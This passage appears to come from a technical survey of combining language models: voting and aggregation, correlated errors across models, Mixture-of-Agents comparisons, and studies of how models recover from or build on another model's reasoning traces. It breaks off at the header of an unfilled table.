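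Once the attempts were ready, TTT-Consolidate took 25 seconds to produce an answer, and the best ordinary aggregator took 55 seconds. Most of that difference arose because the test allowed the ordinary aggregator twice as many tokens. With the same limit, an ordinary aggregator took 26 seconds. TTT-Consolidate needed about 6 gigabytes more memory, and it requires access to the model's parameters, which rules out most commercial models.

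## Is a mix of different models better than many samples from one?

In most of the voting and aggregation experiments so far, a single model wrote all the attempts. If that model misunderstands a question, most of its attempts will go wrong in the same way, and a vote will select the wrong answer. Different models should make different mistakes, so their wrong answers would split the vote while their correct answers would agree. But one model is usually better than the others, so mixing them means replacing some of its attempts with those of weaker models.

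### How good does a weaker voter have to be?

Suppose each question has one right and one wrong answer, and three models vote independently. If each is right 80% of the time, at least two are right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, so the majority vote is almost 10 percentage points more accurate than any one model.

Replacing two of the three models with ones that are right 60% of the time makes the majority vote less accurate than the remaining strong model alone, which is right 80% of the time. The probability that the strong model and at least one weak model are right is 0.8 × (1 − 0.4²) = 0.672. The probability that the strong model is wrong and both weak models are right is 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.072. The vote is therefore right with probability 0.744.

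In this setup, the two weaker models each have to be right more than two-thirds of the time for the vote to beat a best model that is right 80% of the time. If the best model is right 95% of the time, the other two have to be right more than 81% of the time. Weak voters do less harm when there are many possible wrong answers, because they can outvote the best model only if they choose the same wrong answer.

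### How much do shared errors reduce the value of a vote?

Repeated attempts at one question can be independent, but over a whole test they tend to succeed and fail together, because some questions are harder than others. The correlation ρ between two votes is 0 if one being right has no bearing on the other, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. As *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* shows, the share of right votes among n voters with accuracy p has the variance

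p(1 − p) / n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For independent votes, the last factor is 1. The correlated votes therefore vary as much as a smaller number of independent ones, the effective number of votes:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten votes with ρ = 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent votes. Adding more votes never raises this effective number above 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

*Think More or Read More?* (2026) extends the formula to k models with n/k votes each. It uses one correlation, ρ_w, for votes by the same model and another, ρ_b, for votes by different models:

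n_eff = n / (1 + ρ_w(n/k − 1) + ρ_b(n − n/k))

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured both kinds of correlation on five tests. The average was 0.68 for attempts by one model, 0.52 for different models from the Qwen family and 0.47 for models from different families. With 0.68 and 0.47, the formula gives these effective numbers:

| | 4 votes | 12 votes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
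| Four models from different families | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

If the models are equally accurate, four votes from different model families therefore count for more than any number of votes from one model. But even the best mix is worth less than two independent votes.

The effective number describes how much the votes vary, but accuracy also depends on how the errors overlap. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) assumes that each vote depends on a hidden score, part of which all models share. If each voter is right 80% of the time and the hidden scores have a correlation of 0.5, the vote is wrong at least 12% of the time, no matter how many voters there are. In the earlier example, where p = 0.9 on half the questions and 0.4 on the other half, the correlation between votes is only 0.27, but a very large vote gets half the questions wrong.

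### How often do different models make the same mistake?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

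The next table gives their regression estimates of how a pair's characteristics change this rate, in percentage points. The last row compares two models of average accuracy with two that are each one standard deviation more accurate.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | – |
| Both models more accurate | +5.0 | +13.5 |

The accurate models worth combining are also the ones whose errors overlap most, which limits the benefit of mixing them. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee different errors either. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues found no public statement that the two are related.

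Some of this agreement may come from faults in the tests. Strong models miss few ordinary questions, so questions with a wrong or ambiguous answer key make up a larger share of their apparent errors. Liu examined the six GPQA questions on which four models gave the same answer and it was marked wrong. Two of the answers were right but in an unexpected format. On a third question, all four models gave an energy per mole while the key gave it per gram.

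More recent measurements also find large overlaps:

- In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models acting as judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so their votes counted as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case.
- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.
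- In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made trading calls with a correlation of 0.96, which makes three votes worth 1.03. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected from independent votes.

Forecasts and trading decisions depend on events that no model can predict, so a surprise makes all the models wrong at once. The lower correlations on mathematics and science are therefore more relevant to shared reasoning.

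Newer models from the same developer are still only slightly more correlated than models from different developers. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) compared 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The average correlation was 0.40 within families and 0.38 between them.

### Mixture-of-Agents and the single-model reply

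*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) made an influential case for mixing different models. In its method, several models answer a prompt separately. Each model in the next layer reads all of these answers and writes a new one, and further layers can repeat this step. In the last layer, a single aggregator model writes the final answer.

AlpacaEval 2.0 is a set of 805 everyday instructions. A model based on GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference answer by GPT-4, and the score is the share of comparisons won, adjusted for answer length. Six open models combined in three layers scored 65.1%, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the six.

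In a test of whether diversity mattered, the aggregator Qwen1.5-110B received either one answer from each of the six models or six answers from a single model. It scored 61.3% with the mixed answers and 56.7% with the single model's answers.

In reply, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, took all six answers from WizardLM-2 8x22B, the strongest of the six models on this test. They call this Self-MoA. It scored 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for the mix. The two results look contradictory, but Wang and colleagues' own data largely agree with Li and colleagues':

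| Answers the aggregator reads | Wang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One from each of six models | 61.3 | 59.1 |
| Six from Qwen1.5-110B | 56.7 | – |
| Six from WizardLM-2 8x22B | 63.8 | 65.7 |

The single model that the mix beat in the original comparison was apparently Qwen1.5-110B, a middling model, since the same 56.7% appears for it in a second experiment. In that experiment, repeated samples from WizardLM, the best model, led to a higher score than the mix.

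AlpacaEval measures a judge's preferences, so Li and colleagues also used tests with definite answers. They chose three small models, each the best of the three at one subject: general knowledge (MMLU), predicting what Python functions do (CRUX) or mathematics (MATH). An aggregator then combined six answers, either from one of 13 mixes of these models or from only the best model for that subject.

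| | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model for the subject, one answer | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 |
| Best of the 13 mixes | 68.9 | 47.0 | 67.6 |
| Six answers from the best model | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 |
| The same, with the best model as aggregator | 69.0 | 52.6 | 69.8 |

On CRUX and MATH, even the best mix did worse than a single answer from the specialist. On MATH, aggregation hardly helped at all.

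Li and colleagues then varied the mix and the randomness of the sampling, and fitted the equation

t = αq + βd + γ

where t is the final accuracy, q the average accuracy of the models being read, and d the diversity of their answers. With q and d measured in standard deviations, α was 2.6 on MMLU, 4.5 on CRUX and 4.7 on MATH, while β was 1.8, 1.4 and 2.8. Both help, but quality helps 1.4 to 3.2 times as much, and adding a weaker model usually trades quality for diversity.

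Mixing did slightly better when the subject of each question was unknown. The model with the best overall average scored 59.7% with six of its own answers, and the best mix scored 60.0%, a very small lead for the best of 13 candidates. Mixing models of similar strength showed no clear advantage either. On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B score almost the same alone. Combining six answers from Llama gave 71.3%, three from each gave 70.7%, and six from Qwen gave 69.0%.

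### Do current models gain from mixing?

All of those models are old, but Chen's results from 2026 are similar. Across every possible trio of the 15 models, a majority vote scored on average 10 points below the trio's best member on MMLU-Pro and 2 points below it on a set of easier tests.

The result was different when the models were closer in strength. Chen took six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5% and compared one attempt by each of three of them with three attempts by the best model. The mix scored 2.7 points higher on average, and its lead ranged from 1.0 to 5.0 points across 60 ways of splitting the data. The correlation was 0.42 between models and 0.80 between attempts by the best one, so three votes were equivalent to 1.6 independent votes in the mix and 1.2 from the single model. On MATH-500, the lead was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

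Choosing models for diversity adds little if they differ in strength. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) formed groups of five models and averaged the results over ten tests:

| | Chosen for diversity | Similar ability, not chosen for diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Average member | 65.5 | 65.4 |
| Most common answer | 78.1 | 76.8 |
| Best member | 84.7 | 84.4 |

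The vote scored 11 to 13 points higher than the average member, and about one of those points came from choosing members for diversity. It still scored more than 6 points below the best member. Voting therefore makes sense mainly for someone who doesn't know which model is best, and testing the models on a few hundred questions with known answers would usually be enough to find out.

Liu reports the strongest result in favour of mixing. On AIME 2024, a majority vote among one answer each from Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 scored 70.0%. A vote among 32 attempts by Qwen alone scored 43.3%, solving eight fewer problems.

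But Qwen was a poor choice for the single model, since removing it from the panel raised the panel's score to about 77%. Liu also ran a fairer comparison, in which each of the four models cast all four votes itself. The mix beat their average of 57.5% by 12.5 points. If Qwen scored around 40%, the other three averaged about 63%, only about two problems behind the mix. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the difference between the mix and the average ranged from −0.8 to +3.6 points for panels of two to four votes.

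The models in this study also scored surprisingly low. The panel scored 70.0%, about the same as DeepSeek's distilled 32B model alone on AIME 2024 with 32,000 tokens to reason (70.8%). Liu's models probably reasoned much less, so the result may not carry over to models that reason at length.

Long reasoning could make mixing models either more or less useful. In Althoubi's tests, reasoning made a model's samples share the same wrong answer more often, which reduces the value of sampling one model repeatedly. But reasoning also makes models more accurate, and different models' errors overlap more as the models become more accurate, which reduces the value of mixing them. The tests here don't show which effect is larger.

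### Can a vote find the model that is right?

Even when a vote fails, some model in the group has often given the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The best model scored 90.5%, but a vote among all 15 scored only 84.3%. The paper attributes the vote's lower score to correlated errors, because the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Including weak models in the vote may also have lowered its score.

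It also concludes that the group "knows" the answers, but 15 random guesses among four options would include the right one 98.7% of the time. Chen's results show how much the question format matters. On 79 multiple-choice GPQA questions, at least one model was always right. When Chen removed the options and had the models write their own answers, there were ten questions that no model got right.

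No vote or router can be right on a question that every model gets wrong, because it can only return one of their answers. The largest possible gain over the best model is therefore

(1 − β) − a

where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong and a is the best model's accuracy. For 67 models on MATH-500, Chen measured β = 5.2% and a = 83.6%, which leaves room for a gain of 11.2 points. An aggregator that writes its own answer doesn't have this limit.

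The average correlation between pairs doesn't determine β. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.1% of the questions, less than half the measured rate. But the measured rate may be too high. The best of these 67 models scored below the 92.4% that DeepSeek's 32B model got on MATH-500 in *ConfSpec*'s tests, so some of the shared failures may come from the grading or the test conditions.

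### Does mixing pay at the same cost?

The same number of attempts can cost different amounts, because models differ in price and in how much they write. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a vote among 12 models on medical questions scored 88.0%, while the best single model scored 88.3%, and the vote cost 10.2 times as much. The best possible committee had four members and scored 89.4% at 3.1 times the cost of the best single model. Finding that committee required the answer key, so a real system would probably gain less. The comparison uses only one answer from the best model, so it doesn't show whether three answers from that model, at about the same cost as the committee, would have scored higher.

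By contrast, *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that groups of different models consistently beat copies of one model when both make the same number of calls. Matching the number of calls controls for the amount of work more than for its price.

*TUMIX* (2025) comes closer to holding inference cost equal, and it avoids weaker members by getting its diversity from agents that use tools in different ways. It was tested on GPQA, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. At roughly equal inference cost, it beat the best of the alternatives, which included Self-MoA, by an average of 2.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. TUMIX's agents also read each other's answers over several rounds, so some of the gain may not come from diversity.

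A mixed panel can keep its accuracy without using every model on every problem. Liu asked two models first and the other two only when the first pair disagreed. This matched the full panel's accuracy of 70.0% on AIME 2024 with an average of 3.2 calls per problem, and its 95.6% on MATH-500 with an average of 2.2.

Agreement between models can also indicate which answers to trust. On MATH-500, all four models agreed on 85% of the problems, and 99.5% of those answers were right. On GPQA, only 76.9% of the unanimous answers were right. A single model's agreement with itself can be much less reliable. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) sampled GPT-4.1 50 times per question on GPQA. On 77% of the questions, at least 80% of the samples gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

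## Can a model recover from another's wrong steps and build on its right ones?

Votes and aggregators use finished attempts, but when models take turns within one trace, the model taking over has to continue text it didn't write, which may be wrong. In Aya's problem, a model that takes over after the line 240 − t = 9/s can't reach 204 unless it corrects the mixed units, while one that takes over after the correct pair of equations only has to finish the algebra.

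Li and Goyal (ICLR 2026) tested whether 15 open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters could recover from misleading text (recoverability) and build on a stronger model's reasoning (guidability).

### How the tests work

In the recoverability test, a model first solves a problem alone. The software cuts its trace after 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its length, then adds "Wait. Let me think" and the first fifth of a trace that the same model wrote for a different question. The model continues as if it had written everything itself. If it follows the inserted text, it will answer the wrong question, so nobody has to check by hand whether the text is misleading.

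The main math results come from 200 problems that each of the 15 models solved in all eight attempts. Without the distraction, every score would be close to 100%. Li and Goyal also chose problems separately for each model, including some that it solves only part of the time. A model can fail those even without the distraction, so these scores are lower (54% on average) and harder to interpret.

The guidability test uses problems that a model solved at most once in eight attempts. The model's reasoning starts with the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a trace from one of three guides, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B or QwQ-32B. None of the model's own text comes before the trace, because that text might already contain a mistake. The test covers ten models, since the five best failed too few problems to be included. Each model has its own set of problems that it almost never solves, and a shared set contains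 only those that all ten almost never solve.

### Do stronger models recover better?

The next table gives results for some of the models, in per cent. The first column is the average score on five mathematics benchmarks without interference.

| | Mathematics, alone | Recoverability, mathematics | Recoverability, code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 47.5 | 60.6 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 98.4 | 77.4 |
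| LIMO-32B | 67.3 | 29.3 | – |
| DeepSeek 32B | 72.3 | 69.8 | 40.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5 | 79.7 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0 | 71.8 | 46.8 |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6 | 33.4 | 43.0 |
| Average of all models | 67.4 | 74.9 | 59.1 |

AM-Thinking-32B is the best of the 15 models at mathematics, but after a distraction it solved only a third of the problems it had always solved before. Qwen3-1.7B, about a twentieth of its size, almost always recovered. Each mathematical score covers 1,000 continuations, so this difference is too large to be due to chance. The code results cover 14 models because they exclude LIMO-32B.

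A model's benchmark score seems to be very weak evidence of either good or poor recoverability, so someone choosing a receiver would have to test for it. Li and Goyal's conclusion that stronger models are often more fragile goes further than their figures support. The correlation between benchmark score and recoverability is about −0.2 across the 15 models in mathematics and about −0.4 across the 14 in code. With so few models, neither differs reliably from zero, and the correlation in mathematics disappears without AM-Thinking-32B and LIMO-32B.

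The source of the misleading text hardly matters. Most scores changed by less than 4 points when the text came from five other models instead of the model itself. Its length matters only a little. On the individual sets, doubling the text from 20% to 40% of a trace lowered average recoverability, measured at the same four positions, from about 51% to 47%.

### Why is text at the very start so harmful?

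On average, the models recovered from a distraction at the start only 56% of the time, compared with 77% when it came a fifth of the way in and about 80% when it came later. DeepSeek's 32B model rose from 21.0% at the start to 70.5% a fifth of the way in. This is surprising because a reasoning model does little mathematics in its first sentences, which mostly restate the question.

Li and Goyal suspected that the restatement keeps the later reasoning on track, even though it adds no information, so they repeated the test but always kept the first paragraph of the model's original trace. Average recoverability at the start position rose from 56% to about 85%. AM-Thinking-32B and LIMO-32B also improved a lot there, to 55% and 58%, but remained the weakest.

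The explanation is plausible because a distraction at the start usually opens by restating the other question, and without the original paragraph that is the only restatement in the trace. But when a distraction comes 20% of the way in or later, both versions of the test already include the model's own first paragraph, so keeping it shouldn't change anything. Some scores at those positions still rose by up to 34 points, and others fell by up to 29.5. The two versions must differ in some other way, which may also account for part of the improvement at the start.

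An earlier study also found that early distractions do a lot of damage. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed reasoning about unrelated questions at the start of the traces of DeepSeek's distilled models, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters. When asked, the larger models could identify such text as irrelevant almost perfectly, but they often followed it when it appeared in their own reasoning. The team read 30 of the 70B model's failures. The model continued with the irrelevant topic in 28 of them. It paused to reconsider in 29, but only to check details of the wrong problem.

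Larger models did worse in this study when the irrelevant text was short. Given the first tenth of an unrelated trace, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest, and two other model families showed a similar pattern. Li and Goyal's results suggest that this weakness is specific to the start of a trace. When the distraction came at the start, DeepSeek's 7B model recovered 48.5% of the time and its 32B model 21.0%. When it came 60% of the way in, the 32B model recovered 90.5% of the time and the 7B model 82.5%.

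### How much can a weak model do with a strong one's start?

Averaged over the four lengths of guidance, no model solved more than 9.2% of the problems in the shared set. Scores on the individual sets ranged from 19.7% to 35.0%. The next table averages the ten models' results for each length. The last column shows how often the guide had already reached the correct answer in the part the model received.

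| Share of the guide's trace | Shared set, solved (%) | Individual sets, solved (%) | Individual sets, answer already there (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.9 | 15.0 | 6.1 |
| 40% | 4.6 | 22.6 | 12.5 |
| 60% | 7.6 | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| 80% | 10.4 | 38.9 | 33.3 |

Overall, 18.6% of the guiding texts on the individual sets already contained the answer. From the shortest to the longest guidance, the share of solved problems rose by 24 percentage points, and the share of texts containing the answer rose by 27. Most of the benefit of longer guidance may come from revealing the answer. The models didn't always use the answer when they had it. With the longest guidance, DeepSeek's 1.5B model solved 43.0% of its problems, although 46.2% of the texts it was given contained the answer.

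The models have no trouble reading another model's reasoning. On problems they always solve alone, they still solved 98% or more when the trace began with a guide's text. Models also did no better with guidance from the model that had taught them. Qwen3-1.7B, which learned partly from Qwen3-235B, solved 25.6% of its problems with that guide and 33.4% with DeepSeek-R1. Unfamiliar wording therefore doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Li and Goyal conclude that the models lack the ability to finish these problems, even from a good start.

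The test leaves out problems of medium difficulty, so it provides little evidence about them. This probably explains why guidability looks so poor here when SplitReason gained 28 points with a small model that wrote 95% of the text. SplitReason's test included problems that the small model sometimes solved alone, and the large model could step in again whenever the small one called it. Li and Goyal's guide writes once, at the start, and the model has to do the rest. The scores also don't subtract the problems that a model would have solved without help. A model with a real success rate of 5% on a problem will usually fail at least seven of eight attempts, so some of the lowest scores may reflect no benefit from the guide.

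Guidability was higher in code, at 20.9% to 47.3% on the shared set. To find out how much the models themselves contributed, Li and Goyal closed the reasoning right after the guide's text and made the model answer. On the individual sets, three of the seven models did almost as well this way as when they could continue reasoning, but the other four solved 7 to 14 points more when they could continue. Li and Goyal take the first result as evidence that models can't really continue from a guide's reasoning, which is too strong given the gains in the other four. Those four were better programmers on average, so a model may need to be fairly close to solving a problem already to be able to use guidance.

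### Can a model ignore a correct solution?

A model may fail to use even a complete worked solution. Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (*Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, 2025) cut reasoning traces on AIME 2024 problems wherever the model had written "wait" or "alternatively". At each cut they inserted the full correct solution, including the answer, and began it with "Alternatively," so it looked like the model's own idea. They tested DeepSeek's distilled 7B and 70B models and DeepScaleR-1.5B, which other researchers had trained further with reinforcement learning.

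The models often expressed doubt about the solution and continued for thousands of tokens. On some problems they almost always ended with a wrong answer. The team saw only two cases in which a model came to accept the solution quickly and consistently. In another case, a model accepted the right answer about 3,000 tokens after reading it and gave lack of time as a reason.

Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues give these examples but no overall rate of rejection, so we can't tell how common the problem is. It is probably worst on hard problems. A model that can't solve a problem may not be able to check a solution to it either, and Li and Goyal's models had no difficulty with foreign text on problems they could solve.

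A receiver can reasonably reject a correct inserted solution, since nothing in the trace marks it as correct. A model that accepted everything would be perfectly guidable but would never recover from an error. To do well at both, the receiver has to tell right steps from wrong ones. Yang and colleagues found this the hardest judgement in their tests. The models were much worse at judging whether a complete solution was correct than at solving the same questions from scratch.

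### What happens when the error is plausible?

In a real handoff, the receiver is much more likely to find a plausible error in work on the right question, like the mixed units in Aya's problem, than a discussion of some other question. A model can spot a change of subject by comparing the trace with the question, but it can find a plausible error only by checking the mathematics. Recoverability, as Li and Goyal define it, could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well a model handles a bad handoff.

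The results for plausible errors depend mostly on how much wrong text there is. Yang and colleagues had larger models continue from complete wrong solutions to the same question, written by DeepSeek's 1.5B model. This resembles a cascade in which the small model fails and the large one reads everything it wrote. Accuracy fell steeply, and telling the models to look for mistakes had almost no effect. Ending the inserted text with "But wait, let me think again" helped considerably, but accuracy was still at most about half of what the models achieved alone, so a large model would do better to start afresh.

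In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open models and found that a single wrong step does far less harm. They took correct traces for 600 mathematics problems that every model could solve and altered one step between 10% and 90% of the way through. The changes included a faulty calculation, a false mathematical fact, random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia. Most models recovered almost every time, and the smallest, DeepSeek's 1.5B, did worst. The two strongest models were right more than 99% of the time even after five wrong steps at intervals.

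These scores look better partly because a problem counts as solved if at least five of eight continuations reach the right answer. A model with a 75% chance of recovering in each continuation, on every problem, would score about 89%. But the main difference from the other two studies is that only one step of the trace is altered, and the rest is the model's own correct work.

In one experiment, von Recum and colleagues also had a different model continue after the altered step, 30% of the way through the trace. The table shows the share of problems solved, according to the same measure.

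| Model that continues | After DeepSeek 1.5B's text | After DeepSeek 8B's text | After QwQ-32B's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 65.3 | 67.5 | 67.1 |
| DeepSeek 8B | 90.8 | 94.0 | 93.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 97.1 | 98.4 | 99.3 |

The outcome depends almost entirely on the receiver's strength. QwQ-32B lost only 2 points when the 1.5B model had written the earlier part, and the 1.5B model gained only 2 when QwQ-32B had written it. Every sender here had been on its way to a correct answer before the altered step. An escalation usually happens because the sender is failing, so the receiver inherits much more than one bad step. This difference may explain why escalation with the full record did poorly in Ganz and colleagues' coding experiments.

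Errors also tend to come early. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, had Gemini 3 Pro mark the invalid steps in AMC and AIME traces by DeepSeek's 1.5B model, and people checked its labels. More than 85% of the points where the reasoning went wrong came in the first 30% of a trace. The model then usually continued at length with reasoning consistent with the error. So a receiver that takes over halfway through a failing trace will usually inherit the error and a long stretch of text that depends on it. This supports having the large model write the opening steps, as TrigReason does.

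Zhu and colleagues also had the same model retry several times from the last valid step of each failed trace. In more than 20% of these traces, at least one retry reached the right answer. A system that could find the last valid step would therefore solve some of these problems without a stronger model. The rest would probably need a model more capable than the one that wrote the trace.

### What does recovery cost?

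Even when a model recovers from a wrong step, it writes extra text to do so. In the tests by von Recum and colleagues, one wrong step made the trace 9–32% longer for eight of the nine models. The ninth, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, wrote about five times as much after any change, including a harmless one. Inserting a paragraph from Wikipedia lengthened every model's traces more than a wrong step did, and made the 1.5B model's traces more than seven times as long. The extra text could easily cancel the savings from a handoff meant to reduce token use.

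Models usually recover by expressing doubt. In undisturbed traces, about 15% of sentences question the reasoning so far. That share rises immediately after an alteration and returns to normal within about five sentences. Adding the word "Wait" raised scores on logic problems by 20.5 points when it followed the opening of a trace on an unrelated topic, inserted early in the reasoning. After a wrong step, it added only about one point, perhaps because most models already recovered from wrong steps without it.

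The wording of correct text matters too. When another model paraphrased the whole trace up to that point, it removed many expressions of doubt. The receiver then continued in the same confident style, with doubt in only about 8% of sentences. For most models the traces became much shorter, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change, including those that introduced false content. A sender that writes too confidently could therefore make the receiver less careful, even if everything it writes is correct.

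### How does training affect recoverability?

The 15 models in Li and Goyal's tests differ in so many ways that their scores can't show why some recover and others don't. Li and Goyal therefore trained small models and changed one thing at a time.

Li and Goyal first compared teachers by training Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on correct traces from AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. The students did about equally well on MATH-500 and had similar guidability whichever teacher they had, but AM-Thinking's students recovered from wrong steps significantly less often after the first 300 training steps. Students with 7 billion parameters showed the same difference. Since all the traces were correct, the students can't have learned the weakness from errors, and Li and Goyal attribute it to the style of reasoning. Confident wording, which affected results in von Recum and colleagues'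 tests, could explain the difference if AM-Thinking's traces express less doubt than the others, but this is a guess.

Li and Goyal then continued training AM-Thinking's 1.5B and 3B students, which had stopped improving, with reinforcement learning on about 8,000 mathematics problems. Recoverability rose by 15 to 29 points, which closed the gap with the other teachers' students. Benchmark scores rose by 5 to 8 points and guidability by 8 to 9. Li and Goyal suggest that fine-tuning shows a model only successful reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning lets it make mistakes and rewards it for recovering from them.

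Two of the 15 existing models support this result. DeepMath-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B are both versions of DeepSeek's 1.5B model with further reinforcement learning on mathematics. Their recoverability is 88.0% and 82.4%, compared with 60.6% for the original model. They also recover much better in code, at 74.6% and 65.1% compared with 40.6%. But reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee high recoverability, since AM-Thinking-32B went through it as well.

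The last experiment looked at very small training sets. LIMO-32B, the worst model at recovering, learned to reason from only 817 carefully selected examples. Li and Goyal trained 3B models on this set, on 600 hard problems selected in a similar way, and on two larger sets of 8,000 to 8,800 examples. Recoverability was stable with the larger sets, but with the small ones it varied widely between versions saved at different points in training, so small sets didn't always lead to poor recoverability. These versions had almost the same benchmark scores, so a developer who picks one by its score could get a fragile model without knowing it.

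### Can training on failed attempts help?

Reinforcement learning may teach a model to return to the question without teaching it to find plausible errors. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) took the 1.5B model that DeepScaleR started from and trained a version of it with ordinary reinforcement learning on problems from DeepScaleR's collection. They then had the original and trained models each continue from the first 30% of one of their own wrong attempts. The original model's accuracy fell by 12.0 points and the trained model's by 16.9. DeepScaleR-1.5B, after similar training, did much better than the original model in Li and Goyal's test, so the two tests seem to measure different abilities.

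Kim and colleagues' method trains the second ability directly. They used 2,147 problems that the model solved in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches the model almost nothing on such problems, because nearly every attempt earns the same reward. For each problem, they cut a wrong attempt at a point from which the model still succeeded about half the time, then started reinforcement learning from there. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 40.6% to 44.5%, compared with 40.7% after ordinary training on the same problems.

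The next table shows how the models did on 131 medium-difficulty MATH-500 problems when they continued from the first 30% of their own right or wrong attempts.

| | No prefix | Wrong start | Right start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 50.3 | 38.3 | 70.3 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, new problems | 53.1 | 36.2 | 72.2 |
| Training on failed starts | 53.4 | 46.9 | 65.5 |

After training on failed starts, the model scored 8.6 points higher than the untrained model when continuing from a wrong start, but 4.8 points lower when continuing from a right one. It seems to have learned to rely less on any start, rather than to tell good reasoning from bad. It would therefore do better overall than the untrained model only if more than about 36% of the starts it inherits are wrong, which is unlikely when a small model continues from a large one. These figures come from one small model and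 its own mistakes, so they may not hold for text by another model.

The untrained model gained 20 points from a right start, which also supports the idea that Li and Goyal's guidability scores are low because their problems are so hard. On problems within its reach, the model benefits from a good opening, at least when the opening is in its own style.

Training can also start from correct text. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an 8B Llama model the beginnings of correct solutions to problems it almost never solved, and used reinforcement learning to improve what it wrote next. The model's success rate often stayed near zero until the prefix contained the key idea, such as a particular lemma, and then jumped. This may be another reason much of the guidance in Li and Goyal's tests had so little effect. Training only on problems with a prefix also made the model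 better at the same problems without one. This worked even when the prefixes came from a Qwen model, so one model's correct steps can teach another something that it later uses alone. The method trains the skill that guidability measures, though Setlur and colleagues don't describe it as a way to make models better receivers.

Another approach deletes the failed text. *Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write a command that names an earlier step. The software then removes everything after that step and can leave a short note about what failed. For the training data, an automatic checker finds dead ends in the model's attempts, and each one becomes an example of where to go back to.

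The clearest test was a maze-like task in which a 0.6B model could see only the moves available from its current position. Trained on correct paths alone, it solved 3.8% of the mazes. With training on failed branches, it solved 76.5% and needed fewer than half as many steps. A 4B model improved from 65% to 82% on small Sudokus and from 29% to 50% on Blocksworld, a planning task about stacking blocks. (The paper's abstract gives a smaller gain for Blocksworld, 13 points instead of 21.)

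In all these tasks, a program can check every move with certainty, but most reasoning has no such check. The Sudoku results also show that knowing where to go back to is not enough. The notes about what had failed improved the results, probably because they kept the model from repeating mistakes. When Beresnev and colleagues trained longer on failed branches, the models chose better places to return to but usually solved fewer puzzles.

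## What does a model take from another model's reasoning?

Suppose a small model reads the first part of a stronger model's trace for Aya's problem and then answers 204. The trace may already contain 204, so the small model only has to copy it. The trace may instead contain the two correct equations, which the small model then solves. Or the small model might have reached 204 without any help. It builds on the stronger model's reasoning only in the second case, but we can't distinguish the three cases by accuracy alone.

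Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, tried to separate them. Three models wrote complete traces, and four weaker models tried to solve the same problems using increasingly long parts of those traces. The table shows each model's accuracy alone, in per cent. ZebraLogic puzzles give clues that determine who lives in each of several houses and what belongs to them. An answer counts as correct only if every detail is right.

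| | AIME 2024–2026 | MMLU-Pro | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
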